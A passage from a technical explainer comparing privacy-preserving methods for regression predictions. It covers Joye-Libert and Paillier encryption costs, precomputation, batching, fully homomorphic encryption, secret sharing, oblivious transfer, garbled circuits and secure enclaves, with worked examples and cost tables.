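| Middle | 13² = -1 | 1 | 13 × 2² = 1 |
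| Highest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bits are 011, which is 3 in binary.

PrivFL's message space has 256 bits, so the user repeats this step 256 times. In the most basic version of the algorithm, each step includes at least one full exponentiation modulo p, which adds up to more than half a million multiplications with a 1,536-bit prime. The example uses a faster version, also by Benhamouda and colleagues, which does the long exponentiation once and reuses the result. For a k-bit message space, the remaining work is about k²/4 squarings on average, or 16,000 for k = 256, so the total is about 18,000 multiplications.

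By this count, the faster version would cut PrivFL's decryption time from 403 ms to about 14 ms. Mandal and Gong almost certainly used the basic version, because 18,000 multiplications could not have taken 403 ms on a computer that encrypts in 0.8 ms. With the faster version, a 30-feature linear prediction would take roughly 0.1 seconds on the same connection, more than half of it network delay.

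A smaller message space also speeds up decryption. At PINFER's precision, 112 bits are enough for linear scores, which would cut the basic version's decryption time to about 180 ms.

*The Case of Small Prime Numbers Versus the Joye–Libert Cryptosystem* (2022) proposes two faster variants. The "unbalanced" variant makes p smaller and q larger, which keeps N the same length but lets the user compute with shorter numbers. Shortening p from 1,536 to 1,024 bits, for example, would reduce the time for each multiplication to a little under half. But p cannot be too short, because some factoring methods find small primes quickly and another attack works if k exceeds half the length of p.

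The "multiprime" variant uses several primes and splits the message into blocks, which the user decrypts in parallel. In tests on a 4 GHz desktop processor, it decrypted fastest when several threads were available, and the unbalanced variant was the better choice otherwise. Each block is added separately, with no carry to the next, so a score split across several blocks would come out wrong. For regression, the blocks are useful only if each one holds a complete score, a restriction the unbalanced variant doesn't have.

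### PINFER's timings

Joye and Petitcolas also timed their protocols on a 3.4 GHz Intel i7, but with Paillier encryption and a Python program. They averaged 100 runs per model, using random models and models based on five public data sets, including spam emails and breast cancer records. They present the times only as graphs, for key sizes meant to stay secure until dates between 2020 and 2050. Computing time depended mostly on the exponentiations and grew in proportion to the number of features.

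These results are not enough to rank the two protocols, because the programming language, encryption scheme, key sizes and models all differ. Joye and Petitcolas, like Mandal and Gong, used the GMP library for the large exponentiations, so Python may not matter much. The encryption scheme matters more, because it changes which of the user's operations is slow.

A Joye-Libert encryption of a 256-bit number takes about 640 multiplications modulo N. With a modulus of the same length, a Paillier encryption takes about 4,600 multiplications on numbers twice as long. This makes it more than 20 times slower, or roughly 20 ms on Mandal and Gong's computer. A Paillier user would spend about 0.6 seconds encrypting 30 features and about 20 seconds encrypting 1,000. PrivFL's Joye-Libert scheme would be faster in both cases, even with its slow decryption, unless the Paillier user prepared her encryptions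 in advance.

### Computing in advance

Most of the work in a Paillier encryption does not depend on the message m. The user can compute the random factors r^N while her device is idle and store them in about 15 kB, for 30 features and a 2,048-bit modulus. When her test results arrive, she only has to multiply each factor by 1 + mN. With Joye-Libert encryption, she can compute the factor x^(2^k) in advance in the same way.

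The user must use each stored factor only once. Suppose she encrypts the grades 2 and 3 with the same factor and N = 35. The factor cancels when the server divides the second ciphertext by the first, leaving 106/71 = 36 modulo N² = 1225. Since 36 = 1 + 1 × 35, the server learns that the second grade is higher by 1.

The server can encrypt θ0 in advance if it already has the user's key, as PrivFL assumes. In the PINFER example, the 30 powers take about 2,400 multiplications and the encryption of θ0 about 3,070, so encrypting in advance would save more than half the server's work at prediction time. Each reply still needs a new encryption of θ0, or the user could compare two replies and learn about the weights.

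### Many predictions from one model

In PINFER's dual version, with 30 features and a 2,048-bit Paillier modulus, the user downloads 16.1 kB of encrypted weights once, and each prediction adds 0.8 kB. The following averages include the download and, for the original version, the user's key:

| Number of predictions | Original version, per prediction | Dual version, per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 kB | 16.9 kB |
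| 10 | 15.9 kB | 2.4 kB |
| 100 | 15.9 kB | 0.9 kB |
| 1,000 | 15.9 kB | 0.8 kB |

The dual version needs less data from the second prediction onwards. For a model with 1,000 features, the download grows to 513 kB, but each prediction still takes only 0.8 kB. A patient who requests one prediction a month saves no data if the clinic retrains the model every week, because she needs the new weights each time.

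The dual version also reduces the user's computing time. In the original version, she encrypts 30 features and decrypts the reply, which takes roughly 96,000 multiplications. In the dual version, she computes 30 short powers and encrypts one mask, which takes about 5,500 multiplications. She can encrypt the mask in advance.

The server now has to decrypt once per prediction, which makes the basic Joye-Libert algorithm a poor choice. At 403 ms per decryption, one CPU could answer only two or three requests per second. PrivFL already has this problem during training, when the server holds the key. Training a model on credit card data took the server about 495 hours and 4,219,200 decryptions. Mandal and Gong estimate that 24 CPUs would reduce this to about 20 hours. The faster decryption algorithm would shorten training even without the additional CPUs.

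### Packing several values into one ciphertext

A 2,048-bit Paillier message can hold far more than one score. A hospital that wants predictions for many patients can put the same feature for several patients into one ciphertext, spaced far enough apart that the scores do not overlap.

Suppose the clinic's weights are (4, 3, -1), and the hospital asks about one patient with grades 2 and 3 and another with grades 0 and 2. It encrypts the first grades as 2 + 100 × 0 = 2 and the second grades as 3 + 100 × 2 = 203. The server multiplies by its weights as usual but adds the constant once for each patient:

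4 × 101 + 3 × 2 - 203 = 207.

The last two digits are the first patient's score, 7, and the remaining digit is the second patient's score, 2. If scores can be negative, the server can add a fixed amount to each so that their digits stay separate.

In the PINFER example, each score takes 112 bits, so one batch holds 18 patients. Batching lowers the average from 15.9 kB to about 0.9 kB per patient, and the hospital makes 30 encryptions instead of 540. At 16-bit precision, a batch holds 53 patients. PrivFL's 256-bit message space fits only two scores at 53-bit precision or six at 16-bit precision.

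Batches conflict with the defence of filling unused room in a reply with random numbers. A server that uses this defence has to agree on the number of patients beforehand and leave room for exactly that many predictions. It should also count a batch of 18 patients as 18 queries.

Packing the features of a single patient is harder, because raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies everything in it by the same number. The server can get around this by packing its weights in reverse order. If the patient encrypts 2 + 3K and the server raises the ciphertext to the power -1 + 3K, the result contains

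(2 + 3K)(-1 + 3K) = -2 + 3K + 9K².

The middle term holds 3 × 2 - 1 × 3 = 3, and adding 4K gives the score of 7. The patient could also recover the weights from the outer terms by dividing -2 by her first grade and 9 by her second, so the server must hide both terms with large random masks. With room for these masks, a 2,048-bit message holds about five features at 53-bit precision, which reduces the request from 30 ciphertexts to six. The user makes fewer encryptions, but the server does about three times as much work raising ciphertexts to powers, because the packed weights form long exponents.

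A server with several models can also pack its reply. To return ten disease scores, it shifts each encrypted score by a different multiple of 112 bits and multiplies the ciphertexts together. The patient then receives and decrypts one ciphertext instead of ten.

### Choosing an encryption scheme

The best scheme depends mainly on the precision of the scores, the number of features and how long the data must stay secret. The table compares four options at roughly the same security against ordinary computers. The sizes cover the request and the reply for a linear prediction.

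| | Paillier | Joye-Libert | Exponential ElGamal | Lattice-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ciphertext | 768 bytes | 384 bytes | 66 bytes | about 112 kB |
| 30 features | 23.8 kB | 11.9 kB | 2.0 kB | about 223 kB |
| 1,000 features | 769 kB | 384 kB | 66 kB | about 223 kB |
| Message space | 3,072 bits | up to about 640 bits | about 40 bits in practice | thousands of small numbers |
| Decryption | same time for any message | one bit at a time | search for the score | short polynomial calculation |
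| Expected to resist quantum computers | no | no | no | yes |

Joye-Libert is usually better than Paillier for single predictions because its ciphertexts are half as long and faster to create. According to Benhamouda and colleagues, its optimised decryption is about as fast as Paillier's for messages of up to 128 bits, which covers PINFER's 112-bit scores. Paillier is better for large batches because it has a larger message space. Joye-Libert messages must be shorter than a quarter of the modulus length minus a safety margin, or about 640 bits here.

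PrivFL's 3,072-bit modulus may be slightly short for the 128-bit security that Mandal and Gong aim for. Benhamouda and colleagues cite a recommendation of 3,248 bits, and arrive at 3,584 bits for 128-bit messages after allowing for a small loss in their security proof. With a 3,584-bit modulus, a 30-feature prediction would take 13.9 kB instead of 11.9 kB.

*A Survey on Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2017) shows that ordinary ElGamal encryption lets encrypted numbers be multiplied but not added. The exponential version allows addition, but the user has to search for the score among about 2^38 possible values at 16-bit precision. A table of 2^24 values, computed once, would reduce each search to at most about 16,000 steps. Exponential ElGamal is therefore the most efficient choice for low-precision scores. It does not work with PINFER's dual version or PrivFL's logistic protocol, because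 both require decrypting a number masked over the whole message space, which is too large to search.

A lattice-based ciphertext typically consists of two long lists of numbers. The figures in the table assume 4,096 numbers of 109 bits in each list, a common setting. It is much larger than the other ciphertexts, but it can hold thousands of features, packed like those in the example with K, so adding features within that limit does not make the request larger. By these figures, lattice-based encryption needs less data than Paillier above about 290 features and less than Joye-Libert above about 580.

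These figures suit low-precision scores. Higher precision, or the extra noise that hides the server's weights, may require longer lists and larger numbers. The next common setting doubles the length of the lists and the number of bits in each number, which makes each ciphertext four times as large.

A linear prediction does not require multiplying two encrypted numbers, which lattice-based schemes allow. Zhao (2025) points out in *A Note on Efficient Privacy-Preserving Similarity Search for Encrypted Vectors* that searching a database by scalar products does not require it either when only the query or only the database is encrypted. This avoids the two computationally demanding steps of fully homomorphic encryption, multiplying ciphertexts together and refreshing them. A prediction service can therefore use a lattice-based scheme to protect against quantum computers without performing those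 steps, although a user with 30 features would exchange nearly 20 times as much data as with Joye-Libert.

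## How do other private prediction methods compare?

For a single logistic prediction with 30 features, fully homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits need far more data than additively homomorphic encryption. The methods that need less data rely on a third party or a chip maker. The comparison changes if the service returns only a label, because PINFER estimates that a garbled circuit then needs about a tenth of the data.

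The baseline for comparison is PINFER's logistic protocol with Joye-Libert encryption. It needs one round trip, transfers 12 kB and takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, depending on the decryption algorithm. The server learns nothing about the features, and the user learns the score.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption, the server can evaluate a polynomial in place of the sigmoid without the user's help, and return the encrypted probability.

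Bos and colleagues built an early service of this kind as a proof of concept on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It took encrypted health data and returned the encrypted probability of cardiovascular disease. As Joye and Petitcolas report, they replaced the sigmoid with its Taylor polynomial up to degree 7,

0.5 + x/4 - x³/48 + x⁵/480 - 17x⁷/80640,

and observed roughly two correct decimals. This accuracy holds only for scores between about -1.9 and 1.9. *Privacy-Preserving Computations of Predictive Medical Models with Minimax Approximation and Non-Adjacent Form* describes a later method that chooses the polynomial with the smallest maximum error. It predicts the risk of a heart attack in 0.5 seconds on a laptop, with an error of at most 0.0044.

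More recently, in *Cryptographically Computable Self-Learning Activation Functions for Privacy-Preserving Logistic Regression with Homomorphic Encryption*, Pulido-Gaytan, González-Vélez and Tchernykh trained the coefficients of a cubic polynomial together with the model's weights. They used 4,240 patient records with 15 features to predict heart disease within ten years, and compared the result with the fixed cubic that Chen and colleagues designed for scores from -5 to 5. They ran both at 128-bit security on an old Xeon server.

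| | Fixed cubic | Trained cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 69.4% | 76.6% |
| Patients at risk whom the model recognised | 59.8% | 74.8% |
| AUC | 0.752 | 0.834 |
| Time per encrypted request | 156 ms | 129 ms |

The better labels must come from different weights, or from a trained cubic that crosses one half at a different score or more than once. A closer fit to the sigmoid at prediction time cannot explain them, because for scores between -7 and 7 the fixed cubic and the true sigmoid both exceed one half exactly when the score is positive, so they give the same labels at that threshold. Pulido-Gaytan and colleagues report no result for a model trained with the exact sigmoid, so their figures do not show that a trained cubic beats ordinary logistic regression.

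For a single regression, evaluating the polynomial under encryption gains very little, because the user can apply the exact sigmoid to the decrypted score. In Zama's *Concrete ML*, a fully homomorphic encryption library, the server computes only the linear part on encrypted data, and the user's software applies the sigmoid after decryption. A trained cubic could be an exception if its coefficients must stay secret from the user, since she would need them to finish the calculation herself.

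The polynomial also makes the messages larger. With the settings of Pulido-Gaytan and colleagues, a request is about 340 kB and a reply at least 80 kB, whether the model has 15 features or 30. The user also has to send the server a key of about 3 MB once, for multiplying ciphertexts.

Computing time is less of a problem, except for large models. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, computed an encrypted logistic score with 1,150 features in 0.043 seconds on one processor thread, excluding network time. The reply was 0.235 MB, and the key holder had to apply the threshold. *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that encrypted predictions were about 1,000 times slower than ordinary ones, but an ordinary regression takes only microseconds. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for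 a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that one encrypted prediction from a large model took 1.86 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a number into two parts that look random. To share the grade 2 modulo 35, for example, the patient picks a random number, say 30, and computes 2 - 30, which is 7 modulo 35. One party holds 30 and the other holds 7. Neither share reveals anything on its own, as Fang, Zheng and Gu explain in *CRISP*. Adding the two shares modulo 35 restores the grade.

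The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. To multiply them, they need random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose a dealer, a third party who never sees the features or the weights, gives the server a random list a and the user a random list b. The dealer also computes the scalar product of a and b and gives each party a share of it. A prediction then takes one round trip:

1. The user subtracts b from her features and sends the differences.
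2. The server multiplies these differences by its weights, adds the results, θ0 and its share, and sends the total. It also sends the differences between its weights and a.
3. The user multiplies the second set of differences by b, and adds the results, her own share and the server's total. This gives her the score.

In a small example, the weights are (4, 3, -1), where 4 is the constant term, and a patient with grades 2 and 3 has a score of 4 + 3 × 2 - 3 = 7. The dealer picks a = (1, 2) for the clinic and b = (5, 1) for the patient. Their scalar product is also 7, which the dealer splits into 10 for the clinic and -3 for the patient. The patient subtracts b from her grades and sends the result, (-3, 2), to the clinic. The clinic computes 3 × (-3) - 2 + 4 + 10 = 3 and sends her this number with (2, -3), which is (3, -1) minus a. She recovers her score by computing 2 × 5 - 3 × 1 - 3 + 3 =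 7.

With 30 features, the two parties exchange 61 numbers. At PINFER's precision, these total less than 1 kB, and the computation takes well under a millisecond. If all numbers wrap around like the grade above, the secrecy does not depend on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. But the dealer can reveal the features by colluding with the server, or the weights by colluding with the user. The dealer must also supply new random numbers for every prediction.

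Other designs use two or more servers that are trusted not to collude. The user sends each server a share of her features, and the model's owner sends each a share of the weights. Mandal and Gong rejected this approach for PrivFL because it needs additional servers.

### Replacing the dealer

Without a dealer, the two parties can use oblivious linear evaluation. One party holds a and b, the other holds x and learns ax + b, and neither learns anything else. A regression model with one feature has this form. For 30 features, the server and the user run the protocol once per feature. The server picks random values for b that add up to θ0, and the user adds the 30 results to get the score.

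Additively homomorphic encryption is one way to carry out oblivious linear evaluation, since the server can compute E(x)^a × E(b). Another is oblivious transfer, in which the server offers two numbers for each bit of a feature, a random number and the same number plus the weight times the bit's place value, and the user picks one without revealing which.

Suppose the weight is 3 and the grade is 2, which is 10 in binary. For the lower bit, the server offers 5 or 5 + 3 = 8. For the higher bit, it offers 11 or 11 + 6 = 17. The patient picks 5 and 17, which add up to 22. The server's random numbers, 5 and 11, add up to 16, so the product is 22 - 16 = 6. In a prediction, the server combines its random numbers for all features with θ0 and sends only the total.

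At PINFER's precision, 30 features require 1,620 such transfers. With a standard method that sends 128 bits plus one number per transfer, the parties exchange about 49 kB after a short set-up, four times as much as with Joye-Libert encryption. At 16-bit precision they exchange about 11 kB, slightly less than with Joye-Libert but more than the 2 kB needed with exponential ElGamal. The parties can instead generate large batches of random numbers from short seeds, but this is worthwhile only if the user wants many predictions.

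### The sigmoid and the label on shares

The parties can also keep the score in shares and compute the sigmoid from them. Like PrivFL's cubic, this adds work that is unnecessary for a single prediction.

*A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes a common substitute for the sigmoid that equals 0 for scores below -0.5, 1 for scores above 0.5, and the score plus 0.5 in between. It preserves the label but estimates the probability poorly. A patient with a score of -1 would see 0% instead of 27%. *Guard-GBDT* (2025) instead uses a table of sigmoid values at evenly spaced scores from -5 to 5. With 100 steps, the error between neighbouring entries is at most about 0.025, and looking up a value takes a single exchange once both parties have the necessary keys.

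*EVA-S2PLoR* (2025) computes the sigmoid without approximating it. Suppose the score is -1 and the two parties hold 2 and -3 as its shares. One party computes e^(-2) and the other e³, and a joint multiplication gives them shares of the product, e^1 = 2.718. One party adds 1 to its share. To find the reciprocal of the new total, 3.718, they convert their shares into two factors of it, for example 2 and 1.859. Each party takes the reciprocal of its own factor, and another joint multiplication gives 0.269. The shares in this method are real numbers, which cannot be perfectly uniform, so they do not hide a value as completely as shares modulo N.

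Comparisons on shares used to take many rounds, which function secret sharing has reduced. It splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals the function. Each party applies its key to the same masked number, and their results add up to the function's value. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) applies this to a neural network that makes 12,624 comparisons per prediction:

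| | Older method, bit by bit | Function secret sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,549 | 37 |
| Data sent by each server | 13.2 MB | 0.505 MB |
| Waiting time, at 25 ms per round | 39 s | 0.9 s |

Function secret sharing needs only about 40 bytes of online communication per comparison. A regression that returns a label needs just one comparison, so it would send very little data online, but someone still has to generate and distribute the keys beforehand.

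These methods do not stop a malicious user from packing several weights into one score. Fang and colleagues protect neural networks by attaching authentication codes to the values that pass between layers. Their method sends up to 94% less data than an earlier system with the same aim. The user can still choose an extreme input at the start, but the codes ensure that she continues the calculation honestly from there. As with encryption, a small message space limits how much she can learn from each score.

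### Garbled circuits

A garbled circuit hides a calculation made of logic gates. The server picks two random labels for each wire in the circuit, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's output labels under its input labels. The user gets the labels for her input by oblivious transfer. She then works through the circuit, decrypting one output label per gate without knowing which bit it stands for. The server's decoding table reveals the final result.

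Mandal and Gong argue that garbled circuits and secret sharing send more data than additive encryption. Their estimate is for a training step, which needs two multiplications in a row. They give no byte count for secret sharing, only a minimum of two rounds plus preparation. That round count does not apply to prediction, which needs just one multiplication per feature.

Garbled circuits would need an estimated minimum of 2^10 × d × b^1.58 bits for d features and numbers of b bits. Six decimal places require about 20 bits, so a training step with 30 features would take 437 kB, compared with 23 kB for Joye-Libert encryption. A prediction needs half as many multiplications, so it would take 218 kB, compared with 12 kB for Joye-Libert.

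This estimate is probably too low. The term b^1.58 describes how the number of gates in a fast multiplication method grows with b, but it omits the constant factor and so gives only 114 gates for 20-bit numbers. Ordinary multiplication needs about 780 gates that require sending data. Even with a newer technique that halves the data per gate, the prediction would require sending about 750 kB. Mandal and Gong's conclusion therefore holds for garbled circuits, but for secret sharing it depends on the precision and on whether a dealer is available.

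Garbled circuits are much better at comparisons, which need only about one gate per bit. The user could send a masked score as in PINFER's label protocol, and the server could reply with a small circuit that removes the mask and outputs the sign. This needs one round trip. At 53-bit precision, it takes about 11 kB after a one-off set-up for the oblivious transfers, while PINFER's Paillier-based comparison takes 112 kB.

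### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, which the machine's operating system cannot read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, and the user checks this signature before sending her features over an encrypted connection. The program computes on unencrypted numbers, so it is almost as fast as an ordinary service. It can also round the result, return only a label, or check that the features are in range.

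In 2019, Joye and Petitcolas wrote that hardware security modules in cloud data centres seemed limited to business customers because of their complexity. Consumer services have since adopted enclaves. Signal uses them to match address books without seeing the contacts, and Apple runs larger AI requests on protected servers that it designed.

Both sides have to trust the chip's design, the manufacturer's signing keys, the program in the enclave and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that records the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The memory encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever the same value is written to the same address, and the researchers used this to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen signing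 key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected program as a protected one.

Intel and AMD do not intend their products to stop such physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a prediction service, because the patient wants protection from the clinic and its hosting company, and one of them owns the machine.

### Giving away the model or the input

The simplest private method is to send the user the 31 weights, which take about 250 bytes. She computes the prediction on her own device, and the server does not even learn when she uses the model. This is the best choice if the weights are public, as they are for many medical risk scores. It would also have worked for the model of Bos and colleagues, which the patient was allowed to know, unless her records were already stored encrypted in the cloud.

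A company that sells unlimited exact scores should also consider it, since a customer can work out the weights from 31 scores anyway. It is a poor choice if the weights could expose training records, or if the company depends on charging for each prediction.

The user can instead send her features unencrypted, under a contract that limits what the server may do with them. This is reasonable for a clinic that already treats the patient and needs the results for her file. The server can check the input for errors, keep an audit trail and look for signs of model extraction. But a contract cannot prevent a break-in, and the patient cannot verify that the server deleted her data.

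Joye and Petitcolas mention adding noise to the input as a further protection, but this makes a single prediction too inaccurate. Suppose a patient hides her two grades, which range from 0 to 4, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each. In the clinic's model with weights (-7, 1, 2), the error in her score then has a standard deviation of about 9, while the scores range only from -7 to 5.

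These estimates are for one logistic prediction with 30 features. The rows use different precision, security levels and hardware, so small differences between the estimates mean little.

| Method | Round trips | Data | Computing time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive encryption, Joye-Libert | 1 | 12 kB | 0.05 to 0.4 s | the encryption is secure |
| Fully homomorphic, with a cubic | 1 | about 420 kB, plus keys once | about 0.1 s on the server | the encryption is secure |
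| Secret sharing with a dealer | 1 | under 1 kB, plus the dealer's numbers | under 1 ms | the dealer does not collude |
| Oblivious transfer | 1 after set-up | 11 to 49 kB | milliseconds | the encryption is secure |
| Garbled circuit for the whole score | 1 after set-up | about 750 kB | milliseconds | the encryption is secure |
| Secure hardware | 1 or 2 | a few kB | under 1 ms | chip maker and host are trustworthy |
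| Model sent to the user | none after download | 0.25 kB once | under 1 ms | the server gives up its weights |
| Input sent unencrypted | 1 | 0.25 kB | under 1 ms | the server keeps its promises |

All the cryptographic methods in the table assume semi-honest parties. In every row except the last, the server learns nothing about the features as long as the stated condition holds.

*Encrypted Matrix-Vector Products from Secret Dual Codes* (Benhamouda, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for encrypted scalar products to less than twice that of unencrypted ones. The method does not fit this task because it assumes that the user owns both the query and the stored numbers, and the saving requires lists of a few hundred entries. It would suit a hospital that wants to run its own large models on a rented server.

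### Services in use

Some consumer products already use homomorphic encryption, mainly to look up information. Microsoft's Edge browser uses it to check saved passwords against lists of leaked ones. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, iPhones can use it to identify an unknown caller without revealing the number to the company that runs the directory.

Apple's photo search is closer to a regression prediction because the server computes many linear scores on encrypted features. The phone describes a possible landmark in a picture as a list of numbers, encrypts the list with a lattice-based scheme and sends it to the server through a relay that hides the user's network address. The server computes scalar products with the entries in its database and returns the encrypted similarity scores, which the phone decrypts to pick the best match. The design is meant to protect the user's photo rather than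 a secret model.

In medicine, the encrypted risk predictions by Bos and colleagues and by Pulido-Gaytan and colleagues are research prototypes, not services that patients can use.
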